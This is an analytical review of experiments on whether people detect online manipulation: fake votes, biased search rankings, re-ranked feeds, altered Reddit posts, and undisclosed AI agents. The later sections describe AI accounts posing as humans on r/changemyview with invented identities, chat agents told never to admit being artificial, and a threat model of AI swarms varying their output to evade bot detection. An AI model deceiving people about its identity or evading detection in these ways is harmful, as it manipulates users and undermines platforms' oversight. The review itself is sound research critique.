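In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) help to explain why preferences recover. They analysed data from about 14,000 people in an earlier version of the song market and concluded that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. *Culling the Herd* (2016), a randomized experiment with "likes" on a video-on-demand service, also suggests that ratings may resist herding better than researchers had thought.

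A false count can therefore do lasting damage if it stops people from trying the better option. Van de Rijt limits his argument to cases where unpopular options remain easy to reach. The songs at the bottom of the chart met that condition, because participants could scroll down and play them. Reddit comments outside the top 200 and new posts that have dropped off the front page meet it less well.

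Salganik and Watts measured downloads, which do not show whether anyone found the chart suspicious. A participant who loved the song in last place might have wondered why nobody else did, or just thought other people had poor taste.

### Correction is not detection

When users restore a manipulated score, it is easy to conclude that they caught the manipulation. These experiments do not support that conclusion.

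A fake downvote and a genuine one both change a displayed score of 0 to −1. People who see only the score will therefore flag fake and genuine votes equally often, on average. Their detection rate equals their false alarm rate, so d′, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, is zero. Someone who upvotes the comment may just think it deserves better than −1, and would have done the same after a genuine downvote.

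The recovery on the unnamed site has more ordinary explanations. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review, summarises Muchnik and colleagues' explanation, which is that any fake vote, up or down, led more people to vote, and people on the site generally preferred to vote up. These extra voters will lift a comment from −1 whether or not any of them suspects a trick.

If users had been detecting fake votes, they should have countered fake upvotes as well as fake downvotes, but the Daily Herald reported that the next viewer was no more likely to downvote a comment with a fake upvote than an untouched one. Aral suggests that people are more sceptical of negative ratings, which could explain the difference. But users may have doubted that a comment deserved a downvote without doubting that the downvote was real, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these doubts. Researchers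 could do so by letting users flag suspicious scores, then comparing how often they flagged altered and unaltered comments.

A recent simulation shows that ratings can partly recover from an attack even when nobody can notice it. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) models a review site with 50 items of varying quality and no human participants. Simulated users arrive one at a time, tend to choose items with high average ratings, and rate them honestly with some random error. A single attacker submits two ratings, the highest possible for the worst item and the lowest possible for the best.

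The two false ratings distorted the results considerably when an item had no honest reviews, much less when it had two, and had almost no effect when it had five or ten. Part of the reason is that a false rating moves an average less when there are more honest ratings. For example, a single five-star rating gives an average of 5 on its own, 3 when added to two honest two-star ratings, and about 2.3 when added to ten.

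Fujisaki and Yang then replaced some of the users with contrarians, who tend to choose items with low averages. Most of the benefit came from the first 10% of contrarians, and adding more helped only slightly. Contrarians mainly kept the worst item from climbing the ranking. They were less successful at restoring the best item after the attacker had pushed it down, and those results were less regular.

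Contrarians in the model cannot recognise fake ratings, and they reduce the damage only because they pay attention to different items. Scores on a real site could likewise recover after an attack because users have varied tastes, even if none of them suspected anything. Nobody would then raise an alarm, and the attacker could try again.

The simulation covers one attacker acting at the start, so it cannot show how hundreds of coordinated accounts would affect a site. Fujisaki and Yang also say that attacking many items at once does less harm than targeting two, but they leave the supporting results for a later supplement.

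### A signal that did not work

Some artificial signals don't change what people do. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit awards to relatively inexperienced users between April 2025 and January 2026. An award is a paid badge that appears publicly below a post or comment. Some awards came from an account that identified itself as a bot, and others from one that appeared to belong to a person. A private message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery.

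The experiment covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a comparison group that received no award. Over the next 12 hours, no type of award led recipients to write more. Those who received a lottery award from the bot wrote less than the comparison group, but the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for that, so this could be due to chance. Recipients were more likely to reply privately to the apparent human than to the bot.

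An earlier Reddit experiment, with anonymous awards and larger groups, found that awards did increase activity. Oda and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference: Reddit had since overhauled its award system, their groups of about 270 people may have been too small to show a weak effect, and users may have become more cynical about low-effort gestures online.

This is evidence that a friendly signal from a bot does not reliably change people's behaviour, but it does not contradict the voting experiments. An award does not add to a post's score, and the researchers measured what the recipient wrote later, not how many votes the original post later received.

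Oda and colleagues could confirm that a recipient had seen the award only if the recipient replied, and they do not report asking whether the apparently human account seemed genuine. But Reddit may have become suspicious. Six months into the experiment, it shadow-banned two of the accounts that posed as people, hiding their activity without telling them. The other accounts continued without disruption.

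### What users and moderators noticed

The best evidence on whether people notice fake votes comes from a more aggressive test. The consulting firm Thinkst (2014) used fake accounts to manipulate votes in r/netsec, a subreddit about computer security, and the much larger r/worldnews. Radio Free Asia funded the work, which was meant to show how such accounts could influence online discussion.

The results depended on the size of the community. Vice reported that the researchers easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec, which had about 130,000 subscribers. They had less success promoting posts on r/worldnews, which had more than six million, but they could still suppress posts there, in one case reducing a score from 70 to 30.

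At one stage, the researchers downvoted new posts throughout both subreddits, and people noticed. On r/worldnews, users speculated at length about who was responsible, naming suspects that included lizard people and a "Putin bot". They were right that something was wrong but had no way to find out who was behind it. On r/netsec, the moderators discussed the problem sensibly and brought in Reddit's administrators, who could investigate.

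The moderators of r/netsec identified 20 of the 50 fake accounts operating there. This 40% is the rate at which moderators of a computer security forum detected fake accounts, not the share of ordinary users who would notice a false score. There is also no false alarm rate, so we can't tell how many honest accounts the moderators would have had to accuse to find those 20. The remaining 30 accounts would still have been enough to affect a small subreddit.

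Unlike the single votes in the earlier experiments, this campaign disrupted many posts in the same place at the same time. Users could see that new posts in general were doing unusually badly without knowing the correct score of any one post. A few extra votes on one post would not have created such a pattern.

The researchers apologised on Reddit the following year for flooding subreddits with fake accounts. One of them, Haroon Meer, told Vice that they had reported the software bugs they found and published their results, but that telling Reddit's moderators "completely fell through the cracks". He said they next planned to build software to find accounts working together. Vice noted that the community might never have learned the details without the confession.

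## When the order or content of a page is changed

Readers of a rearranged or rewritten page usually have no correct version to compare it with. Researchers have tested whether readers still notice such changes in search results, social media feeds and individual Reddit pages. Most of these researchers asked participants what they had noticed, unlike those who ran the experiments with fake votes.

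### Biased search results

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported the best-known experiments in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. They built a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages about an election, six to a screen. Independent raters had judged how strongly each page favoured either candidate. All participants could open the same 30 pages, but the order depended on their group. One group saw the pages favouring the first candidate at the top and those favouring the second at the bottom, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

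In the first experiment, 102 people from the San Diego area chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rival candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2010. The participants knew little about either candidate. They read a short biography of each, said how they would vote, spent up to 15 minutes using a search engine to learn more, and then voted again. As people do with ordinary search engines, they clicked mostly on the top results and spent most of their time on the first screen.

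Epstein and Robertson then asked participants on screen whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them and gave them space to explain. Participants counted as aware of the bias if they said yes and wrote something that suggested they had seen it. The researchers deliberately left the word "bias" out of the question. This method can miss people who saw that the list leaned one way but didn't mind, especially supporters of the promoted candidate, who had little reason to complain.

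By this measure, 25% of the people who saw a biased list noticed. Epstein and Robertson then disguised the bias by placing one page that favoured the other candidate on the first screen. The share who noticed was 15% when that page was fourth in the list and zero when it was third. Only 68 people saw a biased list in each experiment, so the fall from 25% to 15% could be due to chance, but the fall to zero is too large to be due to chance. One page near the top that favours the other candidate may be enough to make a list look balanced.

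The researchers repeated the last version online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. Of the 1,400 who saw a biased list, 120 (8.6%) noticed. During India's 2014 general election, they showed each of 2,150 undecided voters a list that favoured one of the three main candidates. Only ten (0.5%) noticed, although the voters knew these candidates far better than the Americans knew Gillard and Abbott.

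### How far the rankings moved votes

To measure influence, Epstein and Robertson calculated what they call vote manipulation power:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people in the biased groups who chose the promoted candidate before searching, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. In the large US study, the number rose from 701 to 961, a net gain of 260 people out of 1,400, or about 19%. The VMP was 37.1%, which does not mean that 37% of people changed their vote.

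In *Watching the watchers*, an analysis published by AlgorithmWatch, Zweig objects that this measure adds together both candidates' gains, although a real manipulator would favour only one. The measure also leaves out the control group, in which Gillard gained some support after people saw a neutral list.

Comparing the groups after the search avoids both problems. Gillard was supported by 54% of the people who saw the neutral list, 70% of those whose list favoured her and 33% of those whose list favoured Abbott. The biased lists raised her support by 16 points or lowered it by 21, which is still a large effect for one short search. The Indian result is much smaller. By Zweig's count, each candidate gained 2% to 4% of the people who saw the list that favoured him.

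Epstein's group still cites much higher figures. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) repeats the claim that biased search results can shift between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. The 20% figure comes from India, where the VMP was 10.6% but rose to 19.8% when Epstein and Robertson left out 56 people who had moved away from the promoted candidate. The 80% figure is the VMP of a single subgroup, moderate Republicans in the US study. Zweig points out that anyone who checks enough subgroups will find a high figure in one of them by chance.

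### Whether noticing protects people

In the large US study, people who noticed the bias moved further towards the promoted candidate (a VMP of 45.0%) than those who did not (36.3%). Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search engines so much that they take seeing one candidate favoured as confirmation that the candidate is better.

The evidence that noticing the bias made people more susceptible is weak. Only 120 people noticed, so their true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 58%, and the difference may be due to chance. They may also have read more of the pages than others did, which could have revealed the bias and persuaded them. In India, the VMP among those who noticed was 33.3%, but there were only ten of them, so that could mean a rise from three votes to four. There is also no sign in the results that noticing protected anyone.

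Telling people about the bias is a better test than comparing those who happened to notice it with those who did not. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) did this with on-screen warnings in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*. Without a warning, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier result. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced it to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning to 13.8%.

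Warnings removed much of the effect, but people who received the detailed warning still moved about a third as far as those who received none. Readers can know that a list is biased without knowing how much to discount it, and the pages they have read may still contain good arguments.

### Other topics and repeated searches

Epstein's group has since extended the method beyond elections. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports data from March 2016, when 1,137 Americans searched for information on one of three topics they had said they had no strong views on. This time the researchers did nothing to disguise the bias, and far more people noticed it.

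| Topic | Increase in people choosing the promoted view | People who noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Whether fracking is helpful or dangerous | 30.9% | 50.3% |
| Whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous | 25.0% | 38.2% |
| Whether people are born gay or choose to be | 17.8% | 28.6% |

The shift was largest on the topic where the most people noticed the bias and smallest on the topic where the fewest did. Three topics are too few to establish a pattern, and strongly one-sided pages might be both easier to notice and more persuasive. But half the participants in the fracking experiment noticed the bias, and the group as a whole still shifted substantially.

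*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) examined what happens when people see similarly biased content several times. In May 2016, 528 undecided American voters searched for information about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Among those who searched three times, the VMP rose from 14.3% after the first search to 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third. Of all the people who saw biased lists, 26.4% noticed the bias. That figure combines people who searched once with people who searched three times, so it cannot show whether repetition made the bias easier to see.

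The same paper reports two 2024 experiments on imitations of other services, again with American participants who did not know the Australian candidates. On a mock version of X, formerly Twitter, people read three batches of 14 posts, and each batch included two news alerts critical of one candidate. Other participants saw the same alerts with the opponent's name instead, which nobody could tell from their own screen. The VMP reached 69.1%, and only seven of 322 people (2.2%) noticed any bias. On a mock version of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, six biased answers produced a VMP of 98.6%, and 19.8% of people noticed the bias.

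Bias can be easier to detect when it is repeated. Epstein, Newland and Tang cite an earlier experiment with the mock Alexa in which 4.9% of people suspected bias after one answer and 40.7% after six. The shift in votes also grew, from 43.8% to 65.8%, despite the greater suspicion.

For all of these noticing rates, the researchers report how many people in the biased groups saw bias, but not how many in the control groups did. Some people would probably call almost any list of pages about Trump and Clinton biased, so part of the 26.4% may be false alarms.

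### Whether the order itself persuades

Epstein's group thinks that people learn to trust the top results in a list because they usually answer simple factual questions correctly, and then extend that trust to questions of opinion. Another explanation is that order affects opinions only by determining which pages people open. Someone who reads five pages in favour of Gillard and none in favour of Abbott may prefer Gillard whatever order the pages appeared in.

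In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) showed people with mild opinions on five debated topics search results that were balanced overall but ordered with different degrees of bias. Attitudes changed by similar amounts whatever the degree of bias, which suggests that position alone does little to persuade. An exploratory analysis suggested that people tended to adopt the view expressed in most of the results they had examined.

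This is consistent with the finding that biased search engines can change opinions, because the order of a long list largely determines what people read. But a reader who also opens pages from further down may escape much of the effect, which narrows the claim. Epstein and Li still list the study among the full or partial replications of their work.

### From a mock search engine to an election

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race as:

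W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of them are undecided and the VMP is 25%, then W is 2% of the vote.

Zweig rejects the formula because VMP combines the gains from two opposite manipulations, so it is not the share of undecided voters whom either manipulation alone could sway. This objection to the wording is correct, but the arithmetic works if undecided voters would otherwise split evenly. A 25% increase in one candidate's share then changes a 50–50 split to 62.5–37.5, which is a lead of 25 points among the undecided 8% of the electorate, or 2 points overall.

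Using a VMP from these experiments at all is the more doubtful step. Participants searched with a query or a set of results that the researchers had prepared, then voted again within minutes. Epstein and Li acknowledge that they did not measure whether the changes lasted. Most of the experiments used candidates or topics on which participants had no firm opinion, and the effect was smaller when participants knew the candidates. Voters in a real campaign also see advertisements, news and arguments from the other side, which could overwhelm a bias in search results.

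Epstein, Newland and Tang reply that their experiments may underestimate the effect, because a real search engine could show similarly biased results dozens or hundreds of times before an election. Their experiment supports this only for up to three searches in one sitting, and the third search added much less to the effect than the second.

The same limits apply to the figures for how many people noticed the bias. Someone paid a dollar to read about a foreign election has little reason to look for bias. Committed voters in a real campaign have more reason to look, but they would probably also see bias in fair results.

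### A re-ranked feed on X

A personalised feed offers even fewer clues than a search page. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) describes an experiment that reordered people's own feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign.

The 1,256 participants agreed to install a browser extension and used X with it for ten days. For the first three days, the extension left their feeds in the usual order while the researchers took baseline measurements. For the next seven days, it altered the feeds of about half the participants, using a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the opposing party or support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, it moved an average of 85 such posts per person per day far down the feed. In the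 other, it inserted about 11 such posts per person per day from other participants' feeds.

The changes had small but measurable effects. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party than the control group did, and people who saw more felt about two and a half points colder. In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported about five points less anger, and the second about five points more.

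Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X. They report that 74.2% noticed no impact, but this figure includes people whose feeds the extension had not re-ranked, for whom "no" was essentially the right answer. The separate figures for people with and without re-ranked feeds are therefore more informative.

| Experiment | No impact reported, altered feeds | No impact reported, control group |
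|---|---|---|
| More hostile posts | 72.9% | 73.7% |
| Fewer hostile posts | 73.4% | 76.4% |

If we count everyone else as having reported a change, sensitivity (d′) is close to zero, at about 0.02 in the first experiment and 0.09 in the second. Piccardi and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict from people's written answers whether their feed had changed, and it did no better than chance.

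Many of those who did mention an effect described changes the researchers had not made. Some said X seemed better organised or that they felt better informed. About 4% said they had seen more political posts, but these people were spread evenly across the groups and had probably noticed the approaching election. Another 2.8% said the site had become slower, and they may well have been right, because the extension delayed the feed's first load by about three seconds for everyone.

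These participants had more reason for suspicion than ordinary users because they had installed software from researchers studying social media. But the question was about the extension, not the order of posts, so someone who noticed an angrier feed could have attributed it to the campaign and answered "no". The study is therefore good evidence that people did not trace the change to its cause, but weaker evidence that they did not see any difference.

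### Replacing a Reddit post

*Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that changes the content of a page rather than its order. It rewrites a Reddit post and its comments on a participant's own screen, while the rest of the page still comes from Reddit. The researchers intend it as a tool for experiments, so they needed to know whether the altered posts looked genuine.

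The researchers asked 219 people to look at two posts, one an image and the other text, in r/funny, a subreddit for jokes. For some participants, the extension had replaced the titles, text, image and comments with material from elsewhere in the same subreddit. The researchers also told about half the participants in advance that the posts might not be in their original form. Participants then rated their agreement with statements, for example that the content seemed altered or that they had noticed nothing unusual. They also rated their confidence and described anything odd.

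People gave altered and authentic pages similar ratings, with no statistically significant differences. Warning people beforehand did not significantly help them identify the altered pages or make them more suspicious of the authentic ones.

A study that is too small can also miss a real difference. Mao and colleagues therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen size. They chose half a standard deviation, and the data ruled out anything larger. But that margin is so wide that, in signal detection terms, the two kinds of page would count as equivalent even if 31% of people flagged authentic pages and 49% flagged altered ones. The researchers also chose the margin after collecting the data, which makes the tests less convincing.

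Two posts from one subreddit are also a narrow sample, and the authentic text post was a poor choice. Its author had deleted it, so people saw placeholders instead of its title and text, while the altered version showed an ordinary joke. If the deleted post made people suspicious, that could have hidden an ability to recognise altered posts.

The replacement material also suited the page, and participants had never seen the original. A regular who remembers what a thread used to say would have a better chance of noticing the change. The study shows that newcomers can miss a plausible substitute, and most readers are seeing most posts for the first time.

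### Volunteers looking for faults

Unlike the participants in these studies, the 21 volunteers in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) were trying to find problems. They acted as auditors of a search engine for Wikipedia in three workshops at the University of Glasgow in November and December 2025, each lasting two and a half hours. Most of them were under 35, and many were students. The researchers see this kind of audit as complementing expert audits, not replacing them.

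The volunteers first searched for "famous doctor" by keyword and got poor results. They then repeated the search with an AI ranker that takes account of meaning, and it returned mostly biographies. They trusted this list more but still examined it critically. One group asked whether the people on it were all dead and all men, and noted that most were European.

In the final task, participants searched for Tylenol, a brand of painkiller, with the same AI ranker. The researchers had moved an irrelevant biography from its usual 17th place into the top five. They showed only those five results to make the biography easier to spot.

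The volunteers accepted the list at first, and one note described the results as quite relevant. They questioned the biography only after facilitators had asked them several times to look more closely at individual results. Even then, they disagreed about who or what had put it there. One note suggested that the software had invented the text, and another that it was a publicity stunt by the person in the biography.

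Rezk and colleagues argue that the volunteers trusted the ranker because it had performed well in the earlier task, and that this trust made them less critical. That is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness or the difficulty of the task could also explain the result. The opening exercises had also drawn attention to gender and ethnic diversity, which may be why the volunteers found faults of that kind and missed the biography.

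The workshops had no untampered list for comparison, and the researchers report themes from the discussions instead of how many people noticed the tampering, so the workshops give no detection rate. They do show that telling these volunteers to audit a system was not enough to make them check each result.

### What a warning has to tell people

| Study | What changed | Warning | Measure of noticing | Result |
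|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Robertson, US online study | Order of search results, with the bias disguised | None | Comments after a question about whether anything "bothered" people | 8.6% noticed |
| Epstein and Robertson, India | Order of search results | None | Same | 0.5% noticed |
| Epstein, Robertson and colleagues | Order of search results | Some people learned that the ranking was biased | None in these figures, which show the shift in votes | Shift of 39.0% without a warning, 22.1% and 13.8% with one |
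| Epstein and Li | Order of search results, undisguised | None | Comments after a question about whether anything "bothered" people | 29% to 50% noticed |
| Epstein, Newland and Tang, search experiment | Order of search results, undisguised | None | Same | 26.4% noticed |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Order of X feeds, with posts added for some | None about the ranking, but everyone had installed an extension | Open question about the extension's effect | Similar answers with and without the change |
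| Mao and colleagues | Content of two Reddit posts | About half learned that the posts might be altered | Ratings and written comments | No significant difference, with or without a warning |
| Rezk and colleagues | Position of one search result | None about the tampering, but everyone was acting as an auditor | Notes and group discussion | Questioned only after repeated prompting |

Undisguised bias in search results was the easiest change to notice. A reader who opens several pages and finds that they all praise the same candidate has visible evidence of bias. One contrary result can weaken that evidence, and someone scrolling through a personal feed may see no evidence that it was changed.

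Warnings seem to work better when they leave less of the detection to the reader. In the search experiments, the warnings told people that their list was biased, so they only had to allow for it. Participants in the Reddit study learned that posts might be altered but still had to work out whether theirs were. In Glasgow, the volunteers made progress once facilitators directed them to individual results. These studies differ in too many other ways to prove the pattern, but it fits the evidence from mock elections, where a general reminder to check the ballot did little and a list to check it against did much more.

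Readers of a ranked page have no such list, so a useful warning has to come from someone who already knows about the bias. An operator who has covertly altered the ranking has no reason to warn them.

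## When AI agents join the discussion or write its summary

When AI agents pose as ordinary users and argue in the comments, the votes that follow are genuine, so checking the vote record would not reveal the agents' influence. Voters would have to recognise that some commenters are not people, or notice that the discussion leans further to one side than its human members do.

### Recognising an AI account

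In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), Yan, Jin and colleagues put 786 people into ten-minute text chats in groups of three. Each group ranked items for surviving a winter emergency, debated a moral dilemma about self-driving cars or invented a film plot. In some groups, one or two members were AI agents told to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being artificial. The researchers did not mention the AI agents until the end. After the chat, each participant judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or answered "not sure".

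Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′) was about 0.12, and the data are compatible with zero, which would mean they were guessing. Participants who knew more about AI did no better.

Participants rated the agents as slightly less human than the people, at 5.1 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale. This difference was statistically significant, but they had noticed too little to identify the agents. They also relied on poor clues, suspecting teammates who replied quickly and trusting those with a conversational style. In the groups with two humans and one agent, reply speed did not reveal the agent, and a conversational style was a sign of AI.

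A statistical model identified the agent from the chat logs in 95.3% of those groups, where guessing would succeed a third of the time, so the logs did contain clues. But the model had been trained on labelled conversations with the same kinds of agent, and the participants had no such training. The model might be much worse at identifying unfamiliar agents.

These participants had no reason to suspect AI. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a live game where the aim was to find the AI players. Three language models that tried to identify the AI players from recordings of the games did better than chance but much worse than the pupils. People may therefore be better at detecting AI when they know to look for it and can compare players over several rounds.

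Readers have less evidence when they judge a single text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised 58.6% of fake AI-written content as AI-written, but only 44.6% of truthful AI-written content. Guessing would have been right half the time. Perhaps people suspect AI when a text seems untrue, and so overlook it in accurate texts. The models tested included GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now old. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that AI text became harder to recognise as models improved, so readers would probably do worse with current models.

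In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bot accounts and 86 active human participants. A daily survey asked participants which accounts they suspected of being bots and offered a bonus for accuracy. Nobody reported 38 of the bots. When the researchers pooled the reports, about two-thirds of the accusations were correct, and the rest fell on real people.

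Those bots learned by trial and error when to post, follow and like, and they were not language-model agents like those Yan and colleagues used. Each of the four campaigns started with only five of its 20 bots active and kept the rest in reserve, so some of the 38 may have done little that anyone could have noticed. Still, these participants had a reason to look for bots and an easy way to report them, which forum users seldom have.

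### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a subreddit with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there to test how persuasive a language model could be.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts. For each post, the software behind the accounts generated 16 possible replies, a language model chose the best, and the software posted it after a random delay. Some replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B without further tailoring. Others were tailored to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. A third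 group came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

In 42.9% of the comments, the account claimed a personal identity or experience. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

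According to the researchers' draft paper, quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is much weaker evidence that nobody noticed, since anyone who became suspicious during the experiment may have kept quiet or moved on. The subreddit's rules also seem to discourage such accusations. In their announcement, the moderators had to explain that users could discuss the fake accounts there without breaking Rule 3.

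Users also had little chance to see a pattern. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so readers rarely saw two of them in the same discussion, and a single combative comment with a citation is not unusual on a debating forum. Jaidka and Ahmed, who had the whole collection, found that the accounts argued more combatively than human commenters and cited outside sources more often. About 93% of the comments contained disagreement or correction, and 75% appealed to an outside source.

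Reddit's own systems did better. According to the researchers, Reddit shadow-banned 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks, while the other 13 went on posting (Ho, 2025). A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers revealed the experiment (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Yet Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said that the company did not know about the experiment until it was over (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

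Both statements can be true if Reddit flagged 62% of the accounts individually as inauthentic without realising that they belonged to a single operation. This does not show that Reddit recognised AI writing, because its systems may have reacted to something else about the accounts. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, suggest that the other 13 accounts survived because either the detection software was flawed or Reddit decided not to act.

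The community found out because the researchers disclosed the experiment, as the Thinkst researchers had done with theirs years earlier. The team wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply and told the community's members on 26 April.

The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the researchers had profiled people who had only asked for a debate. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the subreddit's posts, without experimenting on its members. Alpert and Adams add that the researchers falsely told the models that users had given informed consent.

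The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects* reported that the researchers later apologised and decided not to publish.

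Their draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by deltas. Alpert and Adams doubt this result because the researchers did not account for trolls, deleted posts or other bots, and some of the users the AI comments persuaded may have been language models. The experiment is stronger evidence that undisclosed agents can take part in a large forum for months than it is of how many people they persuaded.

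### Agents in a group that has to agree

The Zurich accounts mostly left a single comment in each discussion. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when agents stay in a group and people keep meeting them.

Their experiment was a game for 24 players, a mix of humans and AI agents built on the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. All saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the players at random, and each described the figure in one sentence without seeing the partner's description. Both then saw the two sentences and a score for how similar they were. Human players earned more money for higher scores, which gave them a reason to settle on a common description. The researchers told these players that AI agents might be present but not how many.

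The table shows how similar the descriptions were in the final round, on a scale where identical sentences score 1.

| Agents among the 24 players | Humans | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues found that with only three agents, the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group, and the agents tended to adopt the humans' way of describing the figure, as a sitting rabbit. With eight or 12 agents, the group agreed less because neither side fully adapted to the other. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but players described the figure the agents' way, by listing triangles and squares.

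The agents were only trying to score points and had no hidden goal. Their influence came from starting out with similar descriptions and changing them less than the humans did. When a group contains many such players, a human who wants a high score does best to copy them.

Judging by the numbers of participants, the researchers appear to have run one group for each share of agents. The players in a group influence one another, so a difference between two groups could come from a single catchy phrase in an early round. The drop in agreement at one-third is better supported than the other results, because the researchers ran two more groups with eight agents, one with more accommodating agents and one with more stubborn ones, and neither agreed significantly better. Another group, with eight agents running on a weaker model, reached 0.73. Chen and colleagues say this is because the weaker model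 could not keep its wording consistent. That is plausible, but with only one such group, the result could also be luck.

The recovery at 75% was measured in a group with only six humans. It is also partly a product of the measure, which averages the similarity of every pair of players. With 18 agents and six humans, 153 of the 276 pairs consist of two agents and only 15 of two humans, so agents that agree with each other will produce a high score almost regardless of what the humans do. "Strong consensus" therefore overstates the result, although the humans in this group did move towards the agents' descriptions.

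Afterwards, the researchers asked the human players how much AI had led the group to its final description. The six players in the 75% group perceived more AI leadership than the 21 in the 12.5% group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Someone who sees a group drop the rabbit in favour of a list of shapes might rightly suspect that AI is leading it, without knowing which players are agents. The researchers also showed each person nine exchanges from the game and asked whether the partner in each was human or AI, but they do not report how often the answers were right. Any accuracy figure would need careful interpretation, because a player in the 75% group who always answered "AI" could expect to be right about 78% of the time.

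People were less willing to adopt a description if they guessed it came from an AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In the 75% group this reluctance reversed, though again among only six people. Those six also agreed less with their group's final description than players in the 12.5% group did with theirs. An observer who looked only at the 75% group's wording would have seen strong agreement and missed that the people in it were not very happy with the result.

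### Fake consensus

The agents in that game were not working together. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider what could happen if AI agents did work together. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

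Their argument starts from the observation that people often take their peers' views as evidence, and that this evidence seems stronger when more peers agree. This is reasonable as long as the peers reached their views independently. Suppose a reader has no opinion on a claim and thinks each commenter is right 60% of the time. If five independent commenters all endorse the claim, the reader should be about 88% confident that it is true. If one operator wrote all five comments, they are worth no more than a single comment, and the reader should be only 60% confident.

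A swarm could exploit this by planting the same view in many communities, in different styles and from accounts with believable histories, so that it seems widely held. Varied behaviour would also help the accounts evade software that looks for suspiciously similar activity. People persuaded by the apparent consensus would then spread the view through their own genuine posts and votes.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms would be more likely on platforms that reward engagement and do little to establish where content comes from, and less likely if users move to smaller communities or rely more on verified sources. They acknowledge that Russia's human-run campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. About 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They predict that AI could overcome the limits of cost and speed that held such campaigns back.

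Suspicion also does harm. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could discredit genuine users by calling them bots, and that some bot operators might welcome being exposed because it spreads distrust. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues, participants mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for AI, which suggests that genuine users could easily be wrongly accused.

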